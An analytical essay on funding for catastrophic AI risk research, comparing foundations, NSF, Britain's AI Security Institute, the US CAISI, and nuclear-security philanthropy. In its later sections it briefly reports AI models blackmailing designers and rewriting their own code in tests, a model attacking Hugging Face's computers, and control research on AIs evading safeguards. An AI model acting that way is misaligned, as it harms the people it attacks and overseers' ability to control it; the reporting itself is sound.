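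The House Science Committee oversees both NSF and NIST, yet its members do not seem to have objected to the NSF programme. Open Philanthropy's money was involved at both agencies, but NSF held an open competition with scientific review, which NIST apparently did not. This suggests that the members cared more about procedure than about the donor. However, the cases also differed in another way, because NSF's grants went to universities, which are less controversial than a think tank that had helped write the president's executive order. The members may also never have noticed the NSF programme, which was tiny by the agency's standards.

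The first awards gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, slightly more than NSF had planned for the year. NSF again named its two partners when it announced the awards, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". Most of the projects look like conventional engineering. A Princeton team would build a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots, a team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems, and one at the University of Virginia would stress-test software for autonomous vehicles. Only two project descriptions, for work led from Harvard and UCLA, are clearly about generative AI.

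The call for proposals included some subjects that alignment researchers study, such as systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and ways to inspect a model's internal logic. But it asked for safe systems in general and did not mention extinction. NSF was willing to associate publicly with effective altruism's largest funder, which counts against the deterrence claim, but its choice of projects does not show that it would have been equally willing to fund research on the most speculative dangers.

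### Britain's institute and its co-funders

The British government was quicker to spend large sums. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. That was well over twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, but the taskforce's original job included building up Britain's own AI capability as well as working on safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

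That institute now pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The UK government announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with more than £15 million in funding, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million pledged by OpenAI, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most of the backers below are also from that announcement, and the rest are from the UK AI Security Institute's list on the project's website.

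| Kind of backer | Joined at the launch, July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research institutes | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
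| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

This is plainly catastrophic AI risk research. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control, with profound global implications". But the ministers defended the spending without appealing to longtermism. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited national security and protecting the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in 2026, argued that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it. So a government could fund alignment research for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

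Coefficient Giving is not among the backers, and the published lists don't explain why. The institute might have preferred to keep its distance, or Coefficient might have seen little need to add to a fund that governments and rich companies already supported. The institute did not avoid people and money from the same circles. It took support from Anthropic and from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which belongs to the AI safety field. One of its advisers, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, an alignment group that Open Philanthropy has supported.

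No large general foundation joined either. The closest was Schmidt Sciences, which was already funding AI safety. A foundation worried about its reputation could have joined alongside three governments, and one without technical staff could have relied on the institute's researchers and on advisers such as Yoshua Bengio to choose the projects. It is unclear whether anyone asked foundations like Ford or Leverhulme to join. If the institute did and they declined, their reasons probably had more to do with their own priorities than with reputation or a lack of technical staff.

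### Did American hostility change the budget?

The Trump administration is the best recent test of whether officials who openly dislike effective altruism will cut funding for catastrophic AI risk research. Its AI adviser was attacking the movement's donors by 2025, and the Department of War did the same in 2026. Yet the AI Safety Institute's funding has stayed at its level under Biden. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years.

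In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss many federal employees who were still on probation. Fortune (2025) reported that this might end the institute, because it was new and most of its staff were on probation. But the plan also threatened the NIST office that ran a large subsidy programme for semiconductor factories, so it is poor evidence of a campaign against AI safety.

In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In remarks quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security but did not blame effective altruism. The centre would continue to evaluate AI systems' capabilities and risks. A month earlier, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee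 on competition with China had urged Lutnick to expand the institute's work. They argued that the government needed to understand and prepare for China's progress in AI, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025).

Other proposed cuts covered far more than AI. The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026, partly because of what it called a "radical climate agenda" in educational materials, according to MeriTalk. A House panel rejected the cut. Federal Budget IQ reports that the final law set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from the social science association COSSA, reports that the president proposed cutting NSF by nearly 55 percent for fiscal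 2027, while the House bill would cut it by 20 percent. If such cuts reduce NSF's grants for AI safety, they will also reduce its grants for many subjects unconnected to effective altruism.

The administration disliked effective altruism, but it evidently wanted at least some of the research that the movement had paid for. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched its Alignment Project, the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were planning a programme called AI Forge for university research on AI. Granted AI, which sells services to grant applicants, expected awards of about $750,000 to $3 million and a role for CAISI.

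### The same committee asks for more money

The House Science Committee's later support for CAISI is the clearest sign that the House letter did not reject the subject. In June 2026, two and a half years after the letter, the committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law, with up to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the 2023 letter, sponsored the bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Lofgren, who had also signed the letter, said she would have supported the amendment.

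An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The comparison with 2023 is also imperfect, because the letter was about grants to outside groups and the bill was mainly about the government's own testing. Still, two people who had complained about the quality of AI safety research were now willing to authorise a budget for a federal centre for it that was ten times the existing one.

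New evidence about AI seems to have helped. At a hearing in July, Obernolte pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said this underlined "the urgency of CAISI's mission". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more resources, especially to recruit experts who could earn more in industry. This response is easier to explain if doubts about the evidence had held funders back than if funders had mainly objected to effective altruists, whose reputation in Washington had got worse.

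### Trouble over staff and publication

The administration's hostility is clearer in how it treated the centre's leaders. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director in April 2026, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in. The Washington Post's sources said the White House forced Burns out after four days because officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, as reposted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

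Burns lost a job in 2026 over a former employer, Anthropic. The company's early links with effective altruism may have made this worse, but the reported objection was to its quarrel with the government. Christiano had got a job in 2024 despite open complaints about the movement. The explanation based on ties to AI companies therefore fits Burns's case better than one based on effective altruism, although the objection was political and not a doubt about independence.

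Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. In August Representative Ro Khanna demanded answers about the departures and reports that the centre had been blocked from publishing some of its findings, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared political interference, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

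The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The RAND report that the House members had criticised in 2023 was about one of these risks. The examples do not include loss of human control over AI.

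## Would weak evidence and poor fit have kept funders away anyway?

Weak evidence and poor fit would probably have kept most conventional foundations out of catastrophic AI risk research before 2023, even if effective altruists had never taken up the subject. Nobody could measure whether the work was succeeding, and foundations devoted to justice and civil rights saw more pressing uses for their money. A shortage of expert staff and the field's ties to AI companies also discouraged funding, but each explains less. The evidence has improved a great deal since 2023 and conventional foundations have hardly responded, so weak evidence can't be the whole explanation.

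### A danger nobody has observed

Funders of work on AI catastrophe have no earlier catastrophes to learn from, as Campos and Schiff point out, and if none happens they can't tell whether their grants helped. A health charity, by contrast, can vaccinate one district, compare it with the next and change its methods. Funders of work on AI catastrophe have to rely on indirect signs, such as a company adopting a safety test, and whether such a sign is good news depends on the funder's theory of how a catastrophe would happen.

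Even people who share the field's assumptions disagree about whether particular grants did good or harm. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some in the field think this helped speed up the development of dangerous systems. Others think OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, closed one of its core programmes because it was seriously worried that the programme might have done more harm than good. Funders new to the field therefore had little hope of telling whether such work made the world safer.

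The size of the risk is just as disputed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers estimate risks from past cases, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which we might trust if their past forecasts had been right.

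Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

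Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores barely differ. If the floor is ε (here 0.01), the average gap between their scores under the usual logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε², while the random variation in scores doesn't shrink with ε. Telling the two apart therefore takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

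I find this a persuasive argument against relying on the numbers, but a weaker one against funding the research. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about governments, which they think should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A foundation is a private decision maker. As a reader commented beneath the essay, uncertainty can also count against either side. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. A foundation could reasonably conclude that such a poorly understood danger deserves more study, but it would still have no way to find out what its money had achieved.

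### A 2018 proposal under an ordinary grant test

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a research programme on AI governance in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute recommended $276,000 for it. According to the abstract in the institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, AI with human-level general abilities might arrive this century, and the median AI researcher in one survey saw at least a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The abstract also states that avoiding the worst risks would take institutions that did not yet exist, and that very few academics had studied how to design them. The institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* lists the planned outputs as academic publications, workshops and consultations with leading people in AI development and policy.

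For comparison, the MacArthur Foundation was then running 100&Change, a competition for a single $100 million grant. Judges using the *100&Change Scoring Rubric* gave their highest marks for rigorous evidence that a solution had already produced practical results. They also considered whether the team had the skills and experience to deliver it. MacArthur explains in the *100&Change Judging Criteria* that it wanted evidence that a proposal had worked at least once, on some scale.

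| What a funder might ask for | What Dafoe's proposal offered | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Publications, workshops, consultations | Easy to count, but no sign of whether catastrophe has become less likely |
| Proof that the approach has worked | A plan to study institutions that did not exist | Fails |
| Peer-reviewed track record | Published work in political science, but very little literature on this subject | Partly passes |
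| Credentials | An assistant professor at Yale | Passes |

Campos and Schiff say the field often had to fund people without recognised credentials, and that its researchers shared work on forums without formal peer review. Neither criticism fits this proposal well. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* promised confidential expert review, much like that of American science agencies. The institute's other grants in that round included projects at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge, so a foundation that insisted on academic credentials could have found applicants who had them.

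There was also no shortage of applicants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and the institute awarded $2 million, about 4 percent of the amount requested. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but a conventional funder would have had plenty to choose from that year.

MacArthur's test was also much stricter than most. The foundation designed the competition to expand ideas that others had already tested, partly because it thought philanthropists too often wanted to be the first to fund something. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Giving Away $100 Million* (2017), the foundation quotes its president describing philanthropy as the best source of society's "risk capital". Few foundations would demand proof of past success before making a grant of $276,000. Foundations regularly pay for policy research and human rights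 work whose effects nobody can measure, so I doubt that the lack of measurable outcomes was enough by itself to rule out Dafoe's proposal.

More importantly, human rights funders can usually see the harm they are trying to prevent. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that facial-recognition tools had racial and gender biases, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits their work with persuading Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. A foundation could read the test results, meet people the software had misidentified and watch the companies respond, whereas Dafoe could offer only a survey of opinion and an argument.

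A funder of academic research would have judged his proposal differently, because it expects publications and leaves other scholars to assess them. One such funder, the Leverhulme Trust, did support this work. GovAI, the Oxford group that Dafoe led, named the trust among its funders for 2018, alongside Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy gave $299,320 for Dafoe's research through Yale and about $430,000 more through Oxford. So Leverhulme was willing to share a grantee with effective altruism's main funder. If weak evidence was the obstacle, we would expect this split, with research charities more willing to pay than foundations looking for proven solutions.

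### Whose job is it to prevent extinction?

A foundation can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that someone else should deal with it. MacArthur's later competition is a small example. In 2024 it added "just" to its criteria and focused more sharply on diversity, equity and inclusion, according to *Here's What You Need to Know About MacArthur's Latest $100 Million Competition*. An applicant working on extinction risk could argue that the danger threatens everybody, including the worst off, but a project that helps people wrongly refused a loan or arrested because of faulty software fits that criterion more easily.

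Many AI ethics researchers gave such foundations another reason to stay away by arguing that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from existing harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a critic quoted in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, believed Congress would have time to deal with AI only once. If it spent that time on extinction, it might never return to bias and privacy. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Hiday was right about analysts, who can specialise, but legislators have much less time for the subject.

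AlgorithmWatch points out that, in the argument for catastrophic risk, a large enough possible harm outweighs every other problem, and one that must be prevented before superintelligent machines appear is always urgent. A programme officer who accepted this reasoning would find it hard to justify any other grant.

A conventional foundation with a fixed budget would have had to take money for AI safety from something else, quite possibly from groups it already supported. The European AI & Society Fund found that some foundations saw even work on AI's effects on democracy and rights as zero-sum, taking from their existing priorities. By contrast, civil rights groups lost little when Open Philanthropy funded alignment, because its donors would probably not have given them that money instead.

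Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, went further than the charge of distraction, writing that effective altruism was driving AI research priorities and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. A foundation that believed her would have thought a grant to the field might do harm. Her article appeared in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, but her objection did not depend on the scandal.

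By then the two fields were already quarrelling, a dispute Campos and Schiff trace to disagreement over which problems mattered more. Some AI ethics researchers called the fear of catastrophe overblown or even pseudoscientific, while some AI safety researchers said their own problems dwarfed everyone else's. Later events made the dispute more personal. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted the same way when the company pushed Gebru out about two years earlier. Gebru had wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement, but she sharply criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it emphasised extinction.

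A foundation that already supported one side could therefore upset its own grantees by supporting the other. I count this as partly poor fit and partly deterrence, since Gebru accused effective altruism by name. For the period before the quarrel became so bitter, poor fit alone is the simpler explanation for why foundations concerned with justice stayed away. It doesn't explain why funders whose programmes covered science or international security did too.

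### Too few people to judge the work

People who know enough machine learning to judge alignment research can usually earn far more at a technology company than at a foundation. Project Evident, an American non-profit that advises charities on using data, studied 34 US funders that had made at least one grant to help a non-profit adopt AI. According to Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025), 68 percent of programme officers sought outside experts to help assess such proposals, and 59 percent relied on expertise within their organisation. Unlike company foundations, which could ask their parent firm's engineers for help, standalone foundations seldom had anyone to ask.

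These were mostly large funders with an unusual interest in AI, and the proposals were fairly easy to judge, such as a charity's request to buy or build an AI tool. If these funders needed help, a typical foundation in 2018 would have had great difficulty judging a proposal on alignment.

But foundations can solve this problem if they want to. A programme manager at one European foundation told the European AI & Society Fund that they had no specific expertise in AI and would hire contractors. The Siegel Family Endowment, one of Project Evident's 34 funders, asks knowledgeable outsiders for an hour of their time. Much AI governance research also doesn't need a machine learning expert to judge it. A foundation officer trained in international relations could have assessed Dafoe's proposal. A lack of expert staff might delay a foundation for a year or two, but it doesn't explain a decade of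 absence from the field very well. I suspect that foundations more often had no experts because they had never intended to work on the subject.

Some foundations also consider only groups they have invited to apply. The European AI & Society Fund's grantees said that getting introduced to such funders was a barrier for many of them, even though they worked on rights and democracy and often had support from other foundations. AI safety researchers whose money had always come from Open Philanthropy presumably had fewer people to introduce them.

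### Friends in the AI companies

Campos and Schiff suspect that close friendships with people at AI companies make the field's leading organisations less willing to fund work that those companies would find hostile. They compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives, an analogy they borrow from the blogger Scott Alexander.

Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually close. Politico reported in October 2023 that Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, the year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Deborah Raji feared that experts paid by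 Open Philanthropy would promote a licensing system that protected these companies from competitors.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to philanthropy. These are good answers to an accusation of greed, but they are less reassuring to a foundation that worries about people going easy on their friends.

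A foundation could have this worry without having any opinion of effective altruism. Ford and MacArthur, for example, supported Gebru's institute, which she set up to be free from the influence of large technology companies. But the worry can explain little about the early years, because OpenAI took no investors' money until 2019 and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. A foundation that rejected an AI safety proposal in 2017 probably had some other reason.

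The ties have grown since then. Joe Carlsmith, who had led an Open Philanthropy team studying the stakes of advanced AI, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses the wider move of safety researchers into AI companies. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (19 November 2026) that effective altruism had grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Nobody in effective altruism seems to have published a reply yet.

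Williams's article appeared in the Center for AI Safety's online magazine, *AI Frontiers*. The centre organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so this criticism comes from inside the field. Two months earlier, one of the centre's founders, Dan Hendrycks, had made a related attack in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. So people can take catastrophe very seriously and still want to distance themselves from the movement.

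But by 2026 it had become hard to object to the industry ties without also objecting to the movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) treats Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation and predicts that its share sale will bring the movement many billions of dollars. Torres is a very hostile critic, but a cautious foundation might see the connection the same way. If it declined a grant today because of Anthropic, we could not easily tell whether the industry ties or the movement had decided it.

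### Rejecting the method or the movement

Expected value is the main reason many effective altruists give for working on unlikely disasters. It is the sum of the sizes of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The invented figures below show how much the expected value of a $1 million grant depends on the estimated risk of extinction from AI. They assume that the grant would remove one hundred-thousandth of that risk, and they count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

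| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (median AI expert in the 2022 tournament) | 2,400 | About $420 |
| 0.38 percent (median forecaster) | 304 | About $3,300 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | $12.5 million |

So whether the grant is a bargain or a waste of money depends on a number that nobody can check. The hundred-thousandth is also a guess. Counting future generations, as longtermists do, would make even the last row look attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. A foundation officer might well dismiss the whole calculation, and would do so just as readily if it came from a source with no link to effective altruism, such as an insurance company.

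The deterrence claim is hard to test because the methods that raise doubts about the evidence are also characteristic of effective altruism. Effective altruists are known for calculating expected value, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with the movement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, among AI safety researchers, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Many of these researchers also publish on forums that effective altruists and rationalists run. If a programme officer said that a proposal "sounded like effective altruism", we would not know whether they objected to its reasoning or to its association with the movement.

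Dafoe's proposal is a good example because it came from a university and had an ordinary academic plan, but cited a survey of researchers' guesses as evidence near the start of its abstract. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up such guesses. An officer who agreed would have marked the proposal down even without knowing who else was funding Dafoe.

We can partly separate the two objections by looking at cases where only one applies. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, but CSET published fairly conventional policy analysis, and Hewlett supported it. The National Science Foundation took Open Philanthropy's money for a programme with ordinary scientific review. Both funders accepted the association when the methods were familiar, which suggests that the methods mattered more, at least to them. The reverse case would be a conventional funder paying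 for forecasts of extinction from people with no links to the movement. I know of no clear example, but there were few such people to fund.

Some people in the field disliked effective altruism but not its concern with catastrophic risk. Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". This is one recollection from an opponent of the movement, and the colleague was not a funder. Still, it shows that people who worried about catastrophe could strongly dislike the movement even before FTX collapsed, so we should not assume that every objection was about method.

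The objections can also reinforce each other. An officer who had read several weak proposals from effective altruists might reject the next one after a quick look. The link with effective altruism would then have deterred the officer, even if the officer cared only about evidence.

### Better evidence since 2023

If weak evidence was the main obstacle, funders should have become more interested as the evidence improved. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that experiments increasingly supported arguments that had been theoretical. GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. In artificial tests, other models had secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers. Experts and forecasters in one survey had estimated that an AI matching top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by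 2028. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities.

Coefficient was trying to attract donors, so it had reason to choose alarming examples. But the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was an attack on a real company, not a laboratory exercise.

The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't think such incidents support the older fears. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames recent incidents on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence, and thinks the companies could prevent these incidents by following common-sense safety rules. But he also wants outside intervention. A foundation could agree with him that superintelligence is a fantasy and still pay for research on how to stop AI companies from causing serious harm.

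Applicants can also now offer more of the evidence that funders ordinarily look for. With Open Philanthropy's support, Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a set of tasks that testers now use to measure AI models' hacking ability before release. Redwood Research developed ways of keeping AI systems safe even when they try to evade their safeguards, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have taken up this work. Funders can see that people use these results, and Dafoe could not have promised them that in 2018. But nobody can yet show how much this research reduces the chance of extinction, and the evidence remains much better for risks from hacking and biological weapons than for a permanent loss of human control.

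If weak evidence kept conventional funders away, they should begin to enter the field after 2023, starting with cybersecurity and biological risks. Science funders should move before foundations that work on justice. Governments have roughly followed this pattern. Britain is paying for alignment research, and the House committee that criticised the field's methods in 2023 later voted to authorise more money for federal testing of AI.

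Conventional foundations mostly have not funded research on catastrophic AI risk. The European AI & Society Fund found that foundations move slowly, but slowness is a poor explanation here because two coalitions of foundations announced large sums for other AI work in 2023 and 2025.

For the foundations in those coalitions, poor fit is a better explanation than weak evidence for their continued absence from catastrophic risk research. They had chosen to focus on democracy, workers and civil rights, and better tests of an AI model's hacking ability gave them little reason to change. But a lasting dislike of effective altruists would produce the same pattern, and the foundations' grants alone can't rule it out. Foundations with existing programmes in cybersecurity or biological security are a better test, because they can now fund measurable work on AI within their missions. If they keep refusing,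 neither weak evidence nor poor fit will be a convincing reason.

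## Did other catastrophic risks attract conventional funders?

Conventional foundations have funded work on nuclear and biological catastrophe, but several of the most important ones later withdrew. Neither field began within effective altruism, so if association with the movement kept funders away from AI risk research, these two fields should have found it much easier to attract and keep conventional funding. They did attract more than AI risk research did, at least for a time.

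### Foundations and the Soviet arsenal

By 1991, two American foundations, MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, had been funding research on nuclear war for years. Carnegie started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, and the last was worth $5 million over five years. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard used foundation money to write *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet system for controlling those weapons could fail along with the state.

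That November, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a proposal for aid to the Soviet Union because too few of their colleagues supported it. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other experts to brief Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter stayed to draft a bill with the senators' staff and repeated his briefing to a larger group of senators two days later. By the end of the month, the Senate had passed what became the Nunn-Lugar Act by 86 votes to 8. The act authorised $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, according to Open Philanthropy, which cites the act as an inspiration for its own grants on AI governance.

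The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says the Harvard study led to the act. Soskis (2013) is more cautious in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the evidence on what the foundations achieved. Nunn was already worried about the weapons, and Soviet experts had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thinks Congress might have passed a similar law without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. The best evidence for their influence is that several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their minds within about two weeks, after hearing Carter.

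Carnegie funded work on preventing nuclear war for eight years before it had a result that anyone could count, and until then nobody could tell whether its grants were making war less likely. So a lack of measurable results does not always stop conventional foundations from working on rare catastrophes. But their trustees did not need a theory to believe in the danger, because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima and both superpowers had thousands of warheads. A trustee considering AI in 2015 had no comparable evidence.

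### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. From 2015 to 2020, the foundation spent $100 million on a "Big Bet", its term for a time-limited programme with a very ambitious goal. This one aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. At the end of 2020, the foundation decided to leave the field after a last $30 million of grants, with the final payments planned for the end of 2023.

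MacArthur's stated reason for leaving the nuclear field was an evaluation by a consultancy, ORS Impact. The evaluators found that grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk, but saw no "line-of-sight" to an international agreement on weapons material by 2030. This explains why MacArthur gave up on that goal, but not why it left the field altogether when it could have chosen a more modest one. Two of the four aims of its final grants were to make the field more diverse and to study the links between nuclear and climate risks. This suggests that MacArthur may by then have found nuclear work easier to justify when it also served the foundation's other causes.

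MacArthur did not reverse its decision to leave the nuclear field when the danger grew. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons, and MacArthur settled its last nuclear grants that June. Two of its programme officers still described nuclear risk as "an existential issue" in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* (Kalionzes and Schlater, 2023). MacArthur left even though it accepted that the danger was real and had four decades of experience in the field, expert staff and respectable grantees.

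*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million, or 32 percent. Alexandra Toma used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations that she ran. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* puts MacArthur's share at nearly 60 percent in a single year shortly before it left the field, though that year may be unusual because MacArthur was awarding its last large grants. Many of the smaller organisations had few other major funders. So funding can become quite concentrated in a field that effective altruists did not build, although MacArthur's usual share was well below Open Philanthropy's in AI safety.

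Without MacArthur, and with no new donors, the total would have fallen to about $32 million. Toma expected it to fall only to about $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which has roots in effective altruism and advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone was spending more than that total on AI safety, so a field with the effective altruist label was receiving more philanthropic money than nuclear security, which had been respectable for forty years.

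Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, calls MacArthur's exit "the latest in a sad progression". Toma's examples of earlier departures include the Hewlett Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had supported some of the research of the 1980s.

Fundraising for nuclear risk work faces obstacles that have nothing to do with effective altruism and would be familiar to anyone raising money for AI governance. Toma points out that nuclear risk falls only if governments change their policies, which takes years, and that progress in one of the nine nuclear-armed countries may depend on similar moves in the others. Politicians rarely admit that a campaign or a study changed their minds, while trustees want results to discuss at their next meeting. The Chronicle of Philanthropy adds that donors see the work as too technical and too hard to measure, a view it calls wrong.

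### Carnegie's new partners

Carnegie, the largest remaining nuclear funder, was willing to work openly with groups close to effective altruism. In April 2025 it launched a consortium with Longview, the PAX sapiens foundation, an anonymous donor and Founders Pledge, a charity with close ties to the movement that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The consortium promised up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, said she hoped to attract funders "focused on reducing existential threats" as well as traditional supporters of peace work.

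The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and made 12 awards worth $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists each project's backers. Carnegie supported eight of the 12 projects, and Longview or Founders Pledge also funded seven of those eight. The grantees included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank.

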